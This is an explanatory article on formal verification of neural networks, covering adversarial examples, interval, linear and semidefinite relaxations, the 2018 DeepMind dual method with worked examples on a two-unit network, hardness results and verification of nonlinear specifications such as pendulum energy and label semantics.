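# Dual, Lagrangian and semidefinite relaxations for neural network verification at DeepMind

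## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing counts the network's mistakes on a sample of inputs, which measures average performance but leaves the worst case unknown. A proof covers the worst case, but an exact one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Much of the research since 2017 has therefore gone into computing bounds, which are at least as pessimistic as the true worst case but take less computation.

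Between 2018 and 2021, a group at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, developed several such bounds with colleagues at Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley and Google Brain to help make learned systems dependable in high-stakes uses. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) calls the group Robust and Verified Deep Learning and lists its members as Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang.

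### Networks, perturbations and specifications

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result, z, through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Most experiments use small images from either MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

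An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the network labels it "race car", again with more than 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same sloth. The largest change allowed to any input value is the perturbation radius, ε. The inputs within that radius form a norm ball around the original, which is a box when the limit applies to each pixel separately.

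A specification is a relation between inputs and outputs that should hold for every input in a given set S. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it as a function F of the input x and the output f(x), arranged so that F is at most zero whenever the requirement holds. For the sloth, F would be the race-car score minus the sloth score. Verification then becomes a question about a single number:

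max F(x, f(x)) over all x in S ≤ 0

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) uses this form throughout. The left-hand side is the largest violation of the specification. If it is zero or less, the requirement holds throughout S. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Showing that a ten-class classifier keeps its label for one image takes nine such maximisations, one for each wrong label. The form also covers requirements unrelated to attacks, such as that an output never falls when an input rises.

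### Attacks and proofs

Searching for a bad input gives a lower bound on the maximum of F. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in S, computes how F changes with each input value, and takes a small step in the direction that raises F. If the step leaves S, PGD moves the point back to the nearest permitted input. It then repeats these steps. Finding an input with F above zero proves that the specification is false. If the search finds none, the specification may still be false, because F can have many local peaks and flat stretches where the search can stop short of the maximum.

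This happens in practice. Kohli and colleagues note that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test suite for verifiers, deliberately recreates the problem. It has 206 counterexamples planted across 26 networks, which were trained so that attacks would miss the counterexamples.

A verifier computes a number that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true maximum, so a result of zero or less proves that the correct label is safe. Running both an attack and a verifier on a test set gives a range for the network's robust accuracy. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, did this for an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, using 1,000 test images and a radius of 0.1. The attack left 91% of the images correctly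 classified. Their verifier reached a verified accuracy of 82%, meaning that it proved the correct label safe within the radius for 82% of the images. The network's robust accuracy on that sample is therefore between 82% and 91%. A less computationally demanding verifier, which they ran for comparison, gave a valid but useless lower bound of 0% for the same network.

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, concluded that "we should verify, but so far we only know how to test." This was a slight overstatement, since exact verifiers already existed for small networks.

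### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it also finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case. Soundness matters more, and the scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect that. In the 2026 edition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

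*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the early complete verifiers and tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Once we fix which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, the network becomes a linear function and the remaining question is easy. Verification is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of these combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to, which was enough for these networks. Today's complete verifiers use branch and bound, which relies on the same kind of case-splitting.

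Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid the explosion for all networks. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for any NP-complete problem, and an efficient method for one would yield efficient methods for all. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in their proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

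*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by constructing networks whose maximum output solves Max-Cut. In this NP-hard problem, we are given a set of points with lines between some of them, and must split the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each point and two hidden units for each line, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). The two units add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the network outputs the sum over all lines. With the other inputs fixed, the output is a convex function of any one input, so moving that input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. These values split the points into two groups, and the output counts the lines between them, so anyone who could compute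 the maximum of every such network could solve Max-Cut.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for one measure of perturbation size, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the smallest change that fools a network to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of its number of neurons, unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also shows that, under a standard assumption, listing the linear pieces of the network's function one by one is essentially the best general method. Soltanalian's main theorem shows that adding small random noise to every weight does not make the hard networks easy.

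All of these results concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian notes that typical trained networks need not be hard. The results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to be accurate on every network. Researchers have to measure how close a fast bound comes to the true value on networks of practical interest, and Ladner and colleagues still describe verification as an open problem.

### Interval, linear and triangle bounds on a small network

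Incomplete verifiers are sound but are not guaranteed to reach an answer. They replace the exact problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce, so its maximum is never lower than the true one. If the relaxed maximum is zero or less, the specification holds; if it is positive, the verifier can only return "unknown". Tightness measures how close the relaxed maximum is to the true one.

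A network that Raghunathan and colleagues use as an illustration is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], a ball of radius 1 around zero. It has two hidden units and one output:

- a₁ = ReLU(z₁), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂
- a₂ = ReLU(z₂), where z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- output = a₁ + a₂

Two ReLUs give four cases. With both units active, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only one active, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2, and with neither active it is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, attained at x₁ = 1 for any value of x₂. An attack can miss this maximum even on such a small network. A PGD search that starts at x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0 never moves, because both units are inactive there and the gradient is zero, so it ends with an output of 0.

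**Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4.** Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit; for the lower limit it does the reverse. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2] and the output in [0, 4]. This bound is loose because IBP treats the two units separately, but a₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1 and a₂ only when x₂ is −1, so the output can never reach 4. The looseness compounds from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the interval bound can be quite weak for general networks. However, IBP takes little more computation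 than running the network twice.

**The triangle relaxation gives 3.** Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed a closer fit. Suppose that z lies between a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. The graph of the ReLU over that range is a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

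a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If l and u have the same sign, the unit never switches and needs no relaxation. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side is a ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two units gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels, because each unit's bound is still a function of the inputs rather than a single number. The relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it allows a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 although the network produces a₁ = a₂ = 1.

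The true maximum output is 2, while the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 and interval arithmetic gives 4. The triangle relaxation can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 3.5, but interval arithmetic cannot. Neither method can prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, although this is true. The triangle relaxation does worse on the Max-Cut networks. When it starts from interval limits, it allows each pair of units to add up to 1 whatever the inputs are, so its bound is just the total number of lines and gives no information about the best split.

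The limits l and u are called intermediate bounds, and narrower bounds make the triangle thinner. Interval arithmetic gives the initial bounds. Ehlers then tightens them by maximising and minimising each neuron's value under the relaxation, a step that can be repeated several times.

Linear bound propagation, whose best-known version is CROWN, uses the same geometry with less computation. It bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The calculation that led to 3 is an example. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anything between 0 and 1. The best slope depends on the problem. Methods of this kind are the core of α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place for 2026.

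### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and weak duality

Keeping all three sides of every triangle produces a linear program (LP), which means maximising a linear function of real variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve any LP in polynomial time, so the triangle relaxation, usually called the LP relaxation, is tractable even though the exact problem is not.

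A semidefinite program (SDP) also has a linear objective and linear constraints, but its unknowns form a symmetric matrix P that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v. In the SDP relaxation of a network, the entries of P stand for neuron values and products of pairs of neuron values, so the constraints can link neurons that the triangles treat one at a time. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for SDPs too, but the number of entries in P grows with the square of the number of neurons. In the abstract of a talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Dvijotham described the standing challenge as finding algorithms that are both tight and scalable.

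Scale is already a problem for the LP. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, arrived at the same triangle relaxation and judged it impractical to run a standard LP solver for every image and every wrong label. They turned instead to duality, a way of getting a valid bound without solving the problem to the end. The principle behind it, weak duality, fits on one line:

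max { f(v) : g(v) = 0 } ≤ max { f(v) + λ·g(v) }, for every choice of λ

Here v stands for all the values in the network, f is the quantity to bound, and g(v) = 0 is a rule the values must obey, such as z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0. The right side replaces the rule with a term that multiplies g(v) by a number λ, called the multiplier. This term is zero for values that obey the rule, so they give the same result on both sides. The maximum on the right is taken over these values and many others, so it is at least as large as the maximum on the left.

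Any choice of Lagrange multipliers gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. In the two-unit network, setting the multipliers for z₁ and z₂ to zero removes the constraints that link the hidden units to the inputs. Only the limits −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 remain, and the bound is 4, the same as the interval bound. Better multipliers lower it, and a search for them can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

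## How did the 2018 dual method bound a network's worst case?

Dvijotham and colleagues built a verifier on weak duality. It assigns a multiplier to every constraint on the network's values, computes the resulting bound on the worst case, and then adjusts the multipliers to lower that bound. For ReLU networks, the bound is never tighter than the LP relaxation's when both use the same intermediate bounds. The method advanced on earlier work in the range of networks and specifications it covers and in how it searches for the bound. The work won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, according to *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a short summary by the same five researchers.

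### One multiplier for each step

The specification must be linear in the network's outputs, as "race-car score minus sloth score" is. Suppose that the network has L layers, and let superscripts number them, with a⁰ as the input. Each layer has a linear step, zᵏ = Wᵏaᵏ + bᵏ, where W holds the weights and b the biases, and an activation step, aᵏ⁺¹ = h(zᵏ). The verifier has to bound c·aᴸ + d, where c and d come from the specification. The Lagrangian adds a multiplier μ for every weighted sum and a multiplier λ for every activation:

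c·aᴸ + d + Σ μᵏ·(zᵏ − Wᵏaᵏ − bᵏ) + Σ λᵏ·(aᵏ⁺¹ − h(zᵏ))

The verifier maximises this expression over all inputs in S and all values of z and a within their intermediate bounds, whether or not the network could produce those values together. By weak duality, the result is never below the true worst case. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, compares the multipliers to shadow prices, the economist's term for the value of loosening a constraint slightly.

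This maximum is easy to compute because no term of the Lagrangian ties one unknown to another. Once we collect the terms, the problem falls apart into small pieces:

- Each hidden activation a appears multiplied by a single number, which depends only on the multipliers. The best a is its upper limit if that number is positive and its lower limit if it is negative.
- Each weighted sum z appears only in μz − λh(z), which the verifier maximises for z between l and u.
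- The inputs appear in a linear function, which the verifier maximises over S. For a box, it pushes each input value to whichever end raises the function.

For a ReLU, μz − λReLU(z) consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If l is negative and u is positive, its largest value must lie at an end or at the bend:

max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u)

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped activation function, so μz − λσ(z) can also peak between the ends. At such a peak the derivative is zero, which gives σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = μ/λ. The left side is always positive and at most 1/4, so this has a solution only when 0 < μ/λ ≤ 1/4. Solving it gives σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2, and z is then log(σ(z)/(1 − σ(z))). The paper derives this conversion back to z but omits it from its final formula. The verifier compares the values of μz − λσ(z) at the two ends and at any of these solutions that lie within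 the limits.

The paper gives a similar formula for tanh, which is also S-shaped. For max-pooling, which returns the largest of several values, it gives a one-dimensional search. For a non-decreasing function without a formula, the verifier can split the range from l to u into short pieces and bound μz and −λh(z) separately on each. Shorter pieces give a more accurate answer.

The set S can also be unusual, as long as a linear function can be maximised over it efficiently. Suppose an attacker may change at most ten pixels, each by at most ε. The resulting set of inputs is not convex, so it would not fit directly into an LP. The verifier can still find the maximum by computing the most each pixel could raise the linear function and adding up the ten largest gains.

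### Searching for multipliers on the small network

In the two-unit network, the output is a₁ + a₂. The paper fixes the last layer's activation multipliers at −c, which here means −1 for each unit. This cancels a₁ and a₂ and leaves the output written directly in terms of z:

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + μ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)

Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit contributes max(−2μ, 0, 2μ + 2). The inputs lie between −1 and 1 and together contribute |μ₁ + μ₂| + |μ₁ − μ₂|. If both multipliers have the same value, the bounds are:

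| μ₁ = μ₂ | From the two units | From the inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2 | 0 | 4 |
| −1/4 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| −1/2 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 + 2 | 2 | 6 |

Setting both multipliers to 0 gives the interval bound. Setting both to −1/2 gives 3, the same bound as the triangle relaxation and the best that any choice of μ₁ and μ₂ can give. A bad choice can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, as the last row shows.

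The verifier finds good multipliers with a subgradient method. It takes values that attain the current maximum, measures how far they break each rule, and moves each multiplier in the direction opposite to that error. When both multipliers are 0, the maximum is at z₁ = z₂ = 2 for any input, so we can take x₁ = x₂ = 0. The rules for z₁ and z₂ are then both off by 2. With a step size of 1/4, both multipliers move from 0 to −1/4 × 2 = −1/2, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. A real network needs many such steps.

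The search over multipliers is a convex problem with no constraints. With z, a and x fixed, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers. The bound is the largest of all these linear functions, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also a global one. Each multiplier may be positive or negative because the rules are equations. The number of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

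The bound is also valid at every step of the optimization. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with most LP-based relaxations, which return a valid bound only once the solver has reached the optimum. Even multipliers predicted by a neural network give a valid bound, and *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* uses such predictions in training.

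### Why the best multipliers only match the LP

For ReLU networks, the best dual bound equals the bound from Ehlers's LP (Theorem 2 of the paper), even though the dual method starts from the exact activation function and the LP starts from a triangle relaxation.

Replacing the exact ReLU with its triangle leaves every dual bound unchanged. For fixed multipliers, μz − λa is a linear function of the pair (z, a), and a linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over the smallest convex region that contains the curve. For a ReLU between l and u, that region is the triangle.

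In the small network, for example, when both multipliers are −1/2, each unit contributes 1 at both z = −2 and z = 2. Weighting the first point by one quarter and the second by three quarters gives an average z of 1 and an average activation of 1.5, which is the point of the triangle where the LP relaxation reaches its maximum.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max-pooling over separate groups of units. In each case, the best dual bound equals the bound from the tightest convex relaxation of each individual activation step. Better multipliers cannot improve on this bound, so a tighter one requires narrower intermediate bounds or a relaxation that links several neurons.

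For ReLU networks, the 2018 method made it easier to get close to the LP bound but did not improve on it. The method was more useful for smooth activation functions, because the verifiers based on linear programming and case-splitting relied on the ReLU being piecewise linear. Bunel and colleagues later found a dual that gives a bound at least as tight for the same multipliers, although the best bound is the same for both duals.

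### How the dual of Wong and Kolter differs

Wong and Kolter had already derived a dual of the same LP. They gave each side of each triangle its own multiplier. The sides are inequalities, so the multipliers cannot be negative, and they must satisfy equations that link each layer to the next. To find multipliers that meet these conditions, they rewrote the dual as a second network that runs backwards from output to input.

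The backward network starts with the weights of the specification and passes them back through each weight matrix. At every unit that might switch between active and inactive, it multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l) and a negative value by a slope α between 0 and 1. Any choice of α gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter also set α to u/(u − l), so they could compute a bound in one backward pass, without searching for the best α.

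In the small network, the pass starts with a weight of 1 on each unit. Both weights are positive, and u/(u − l) is 1/2, so each becomes 1/2. Passing them back to the inputs gives a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. The inputs contribute 1 and the upper sides of the two triangles contribute a constant 1 each, so a single pass gives a bound of 3, which is the best LP bound.

The method does less well on the lower limit of the same output, whose true minimum is 0. The weights are now negative, so the limit depends on α, and the fixed value of 1/2 gives −1. Setting α to 0 would give the exact minimum. The 2018 dual also reaches 0 when both linear-step multipliers are 0.

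We could search for better slopes, but the slopes of successive layers multiply one another, so the bound is not a convex function of them. Dvijotham and colleagues present this as a main difference between the two methods, because theirs solves an unconstrained convex problem directly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* rates the Wong and Kolter bound as the more computationally efficient of the two because it needs no explicit optimisation. Salman and colleagues show that Wong and Kolter's algorithm in effect chooses multipliers greedily, one layer at a time, and that CROWN does the same with slopes adapted to each unit.

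Wong and Kolter wanted a bound fast enough to compute repeatedly during training, while Dvijotham and colleagues wanted to verify networks that others had already trained. The DeepMind method's advantage in generality narrowed the same year, when *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the backward-network approach to other activation functions and to skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Wong and colleagues described the DeepMind method as limited to simple feedforward networks without skip connections. The DeepMind paper claims to cover any feedforward architecture, but it derives formulas only for networks in which each layer feeds the next. Wong and colleagues referred readers to those formulas for tanh, sigmoid and max-pooling.

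### Rerunning the method to narrow the intermediate bounds

The dual bound depends heavily on the limits l and u. The verifier can tighten them, as Ehlers did with the LP, by treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the dual method once for its upper limit and once for its lower limit. It then recomputes the limits of later neurons and bounds the specification again with the tighter limits.

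Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the small network, with a unit whose weighted sum is z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5. Interval arithmetic puts z₃ between −3.5 and 0.5, so the unit might be active and needs a triangle. The dual method shows that a₁ + a₂ is at most 3, so z₃ is at most −0.5. The unit is therefore always inactive and outputs exactly 0, so it doesn't need the triangle, which would have made the relaxation looser.

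Because the search can stop early, the verifier can work on each neuron only briefly. The total work can still be large, because each hidden neuron requires two optimisation problems and, as Salman and colleagues note, practical networks can have millions of neurons. The problems within a layer are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

### Exact answers for one hidden layer

In general, nobody can tell how loose the dual bound will be before computing it. Dvijotham and colleagues found two cases with a guarantee in advance, both under strong assumptions. Both cases require a network with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They also limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so S is a ball instead of a box.

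Theorem 3 covers small radii. Let ν be the length of the gradient of the specification function at the original input, and let K be a limit on how fast that gradient can change as the input moves. If ε is less than ν/(2K), a simple iteration converges to the exact worst case:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the original input.
2. Go from the centre of the ball in the direction of that gradient until reaching the edge, and make this the new point.
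3. Repeat.

After k steps, the distance from the worst case is at most (εK/(ν − εK))ᵏ. If ε is ν/(4K), this bound shrinks to a third of its size with each step. The iteration is much like a gradient attack, which ordinarily proves nothing when it fails to find a violation. Within this radius, however, the gradient's direction changes too little for the search to stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one, so the same computation gives a proof.

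Theorem 4 applies at any radius but gives an approximate answer. It replaces each activation function with a quadratic approximation around the original input. Maximising a quadratic function over a round ball is known as a trust-region problem, and semidefinite programming solves it exactly. The answer differs from the true worst case by at most κε³, where

κ = (1/6) Σ ηᵢ |cᵢ| ζᵢ³

For hidden unit i, ηᵢ is the largest third derivative of its activation function, cᵢ is its weight in the output, and ζᵢ is the length of its vector of input weights. A user can compute κ in advance, and adding κε³ to the answer gives a sound upper bound. Halving the radius ε cuts the possible error to an eighth. But κ is a sum over all the hidden units, so the guarantee can be weak for a wide network or a large radius.

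Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not immediately apply to most practical situations. They also argue that verification is NP-hard even for a single hidden layer of sigmoids when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as it does in their experiments.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiments compare the verifier with an attack on image classifiers at a range of perturbation radii. The attack used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, instead of PGD. Each verification problem covered one image and one wrong label and had a 300-second limit, so fully checking one ten-class image could take up to 45 minutes. The paper reports the results as curves and gives few exact numbers.

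Because of Theorem 2, the researchers concentrated on smooth activation functions, where the method was not simply another way to solve a known LP. They trained sigmoid and tanh networks of several sizes on MNIST. The verified bounds nearly matched the attack results up to a radius of about two of the 255 steps from black to white, or about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly the change that made a network mistake the sloth for a race car. The gap widened at larger radii.

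They also ran an earlier semidefinite method by the Raghunathan group, which bounds the network's gradient and applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. It gave informative bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. The group later designed a different SDP relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth.

A second set of tests used networks trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* describes a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. The researchers believed their bounds for it were the first informative ones on CIFAR-10, though they called the network's quality "rather poor." By Theorem 2, an LP solver with the same intermediate bounds and enough time could have found bounds at least as tight. The experiment is evidence that the search was practical for a network of this size.

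The researchers acknowledged that other groups had verified larger radii on MNIST, such as 0.1, for networks trained specifically for those groups' verifiers. Raghunathan and colleagues cite the 2018 dual for certificates at a radius of 0.05 on networks trained against PGD. Their own comparison used the LP relaxation with intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, and it certified none of the images on their PGD-trained network at 0.1. The dual method could not have done better with the same intermediate bounds, however long it ran. Rerunning it to tighten those bounds might have helped, but the comparison did not test this.

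The remaining experiments tested specifications beyond a single label. One used records from 10,000 code repositories on GitHub. Each day, a network predicted whether a repository would pass 40 commits (saved changes to the code) within 250 days. The researchers wanted to know how often an attacker could make the prediction switch by changing each input feature by up to 3% at every time step. The dual method first worked out which answers the attacker might be able to force on each day. A dynamic program then found the sequence of those answers with the most switches, which gave an upper limit on the number of switches. Results averaged over 100 repositories that the network had not seen in training show that early predictions were easy to attack, since the network had little information to go on.

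The other experiment bounded the error in the predicted sum of two handwritten digits. The attacker could divide a fixed total amount of perturbation between the two images, so the verifier had to cover every division. The network had two hidden sigmoid layers and was trained adversarially. The verifier's upper bound stayed close to the largest error that the attack found, but the published curve covers only one randomly chosen pair of images. Qin and colleagues later verified a version of the task that uses the expected sum instead of the predicted labels.

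## Can a network be verified against a law of physics or the meaning of its labels?

The dual method and the LP relaxation verify specifications that are linear in the network's outputs, such as one score minus another. Many requirements are not linear. Qin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision system, which may safely mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. They extended verification to three nonlinear specifications, which concern the energy of a pendulum, the meaning of a classifier's labels and the sum of two handwritten digits. Other researchers have since used similar techniques to bound the errors of networks that solve the equations of physics, mostly for small problems so far.

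### Why nonlinear specifications need their own relaxation

An LP can only maximise a linear function, and the dual method works only if no term ties two neurons together. A classifier's probabilities do tie them together. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(j | x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

where yⱼ is the score for label j. Each probability depends on all the scores, so a relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, as the triangle does, cannot cover it.

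Qin and colleagues call a specification F convex-relaxable if, given limits on the inputs and outputs, a computer can efficiently construct a closed, bounded convex set C that contains every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). The verifier then maximises z over C, with triangles linking the output y to the input x. The problem is convex, so a solver can find its maximum.

The definition does not require C to be tight. Even a box between a lower and an upper limit on F would qualify, so how well the method works depends on how tight a set is chosen for each specification.

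### Energy, label meaning and digit sums

The state of a pendulum consists of its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. If it has mass m and length r, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its energy is

E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½mr²ω²

A network takes this state and predicts the state (w′, h′, ω′) a tenth of a second later. Friction drains energy from the pendulum, so the specification is

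E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω)

This requires only that energy never rises, although Qin and colleagues call it conservation of energy in their abstract. A network that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would satisfy the requirement for every input.

The semantic specification limits how far a classifier's answer can stray in meaning. If d(i, j) is the distance between the true label i and another label j, the requirement is

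Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ τ

The left side is the expected distance when a label is drawn at random from the network's probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The distance is 0 between car and truck, 0.13 between cat and dog, and 0.28 between cat and ship. They set τ to 0.23, which is above every distance between two animals or two vehicles and below every distance between an animal and a vehicle.

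This test is lenient. If a network classifies an image of a cat as "ship" with probability 80% and "cat" with probability 20%, the expected distance is 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, so the network passes.

The third specification concerns a system that reads two digits and adds them, as accounting software might. If the true digits are i₁ and i₂, the expected error in the sum must be at most 1:

Σ |j₁ + j₂ − i₁ − i₂| P(j₁ | x₁) P(j₂ | x₂) ≤ 1

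The sum runs over all 100 pairs of digits that the network could report.

### Relaxing the exponential

To relax the semantic specification, we first multiply both sides by the softmax denominator, which is always positive. This gives

Σⱼ (d(i, j) − τ) exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0

Each score now has a term of its own. The exponential is convex, so between a lower limit l and an upper limit u its graph lies below the chord, the straight line that joins its two ends. The verifier replaces exp(y) with a new variable a that can lie anywhere between the curve and the chord:

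exp(y) ≤ a ≤ exp(l) + (exp(u) − exp(l))(y − l)/(u − l)

The lower side is still curved. Qin and colleagues replace it with tangents at several points η between l and u, a ≥ exp(η)(1 + y − η). This turns the whole problem into an LP.

The region between the curve and the chord widens quickly as the limits move apart. If a score lies between −1 and 1, the exponential at y = 0 is 1, but the relaxation allows any value from 1 to 1.54.

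The digit-sum specification has two softmax denominators. Multiplying by both leaves one exponential, exp(y + y′), for each pair of digits, where y and y′ are scores for the two images. The range of y + y′ is as wide as the ranges of y and y′ added together, so the chord lies further above the exponential curve.

### Relaxing products and squares

The energy specification contains squares of both an input and an output. Qin and colleagues treat it as a case of a general quadratic specification. They collect the number 1, the inputs and the outputs in a vector α and write

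F = αᵀQα = Tr(QX), where X = ααᵀ

Q is a fixed matrix of coefficients, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The entry of X in row i and column j is the product αᵢαⱼ. F is linear in X, so the only difficulty is the constraint X = ααᵀ, which the verifier replaces with inequalities.

Suppose that p lies between l and u, and q lies between l′ and u′. Multiplying two numbers that cannot be negative gives four bounds on the product pq:

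- (p − l)(q − l′) ≥ 0 gives pq ≥ l′p + lq − ll′
- (u − p)(u′ − q) ≥ 0 gives pq ≥ u′p + uq − uu′
- (p − l)(u′ − q) ≥ 0 gives pq ≤ u′p + lq − lu′
- (u − p)(q − l′) ≥ 0 gives pq ≤ l′p + uq − ul′

These are the McCormick envelopes, a standard tool in optimisation. The version in the paper's main text contains misprints. The right-hand sides are linear in p and q, so the verifier can impose these bounds on the entry of X that stands for pq. When p and q are the same variable, the last two bounds both become p² ≤ (l + u)p − lu, which is the chord of the parabola.

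The relaxation also requires each diagonal entry of X to be at least the square it represents. In addition, X − ααᵀ must be positive semidefinite, which links all the products to one another and makes the problem an SDP. X covers only the network's inputs and outputs, and the hidden layers still use the triangle relaxation.

We can try this on the two-unit network by bounding the product a₁a₂ from above. When both units are active, the product is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², so the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2 × 2 = 4. With both activations between 0 and 2, the last two product bounds become a₁a₂ ≤ 2a₁ and a₁a₂ ≤ 2a₂. Averaging them gives a₁a₂ ≤ a₁ + a₂, and the triangle relaxation limits that sum to 3. The semidefinite constraint does not lower this bound, because a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 with a product of 3 satisfies it.

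### How much the relaxations could prove

Qin and colleagues measured the gap between the share of test examples for which they proved the specification and the share for which an attack found no violation. For the pendulum, they checked a fine grid of states instead of running an attack. They also tested a specification that requires the entropy of an MNIST classifier's probabilities to stay above 0.1, so that the classifier is never completely certain.

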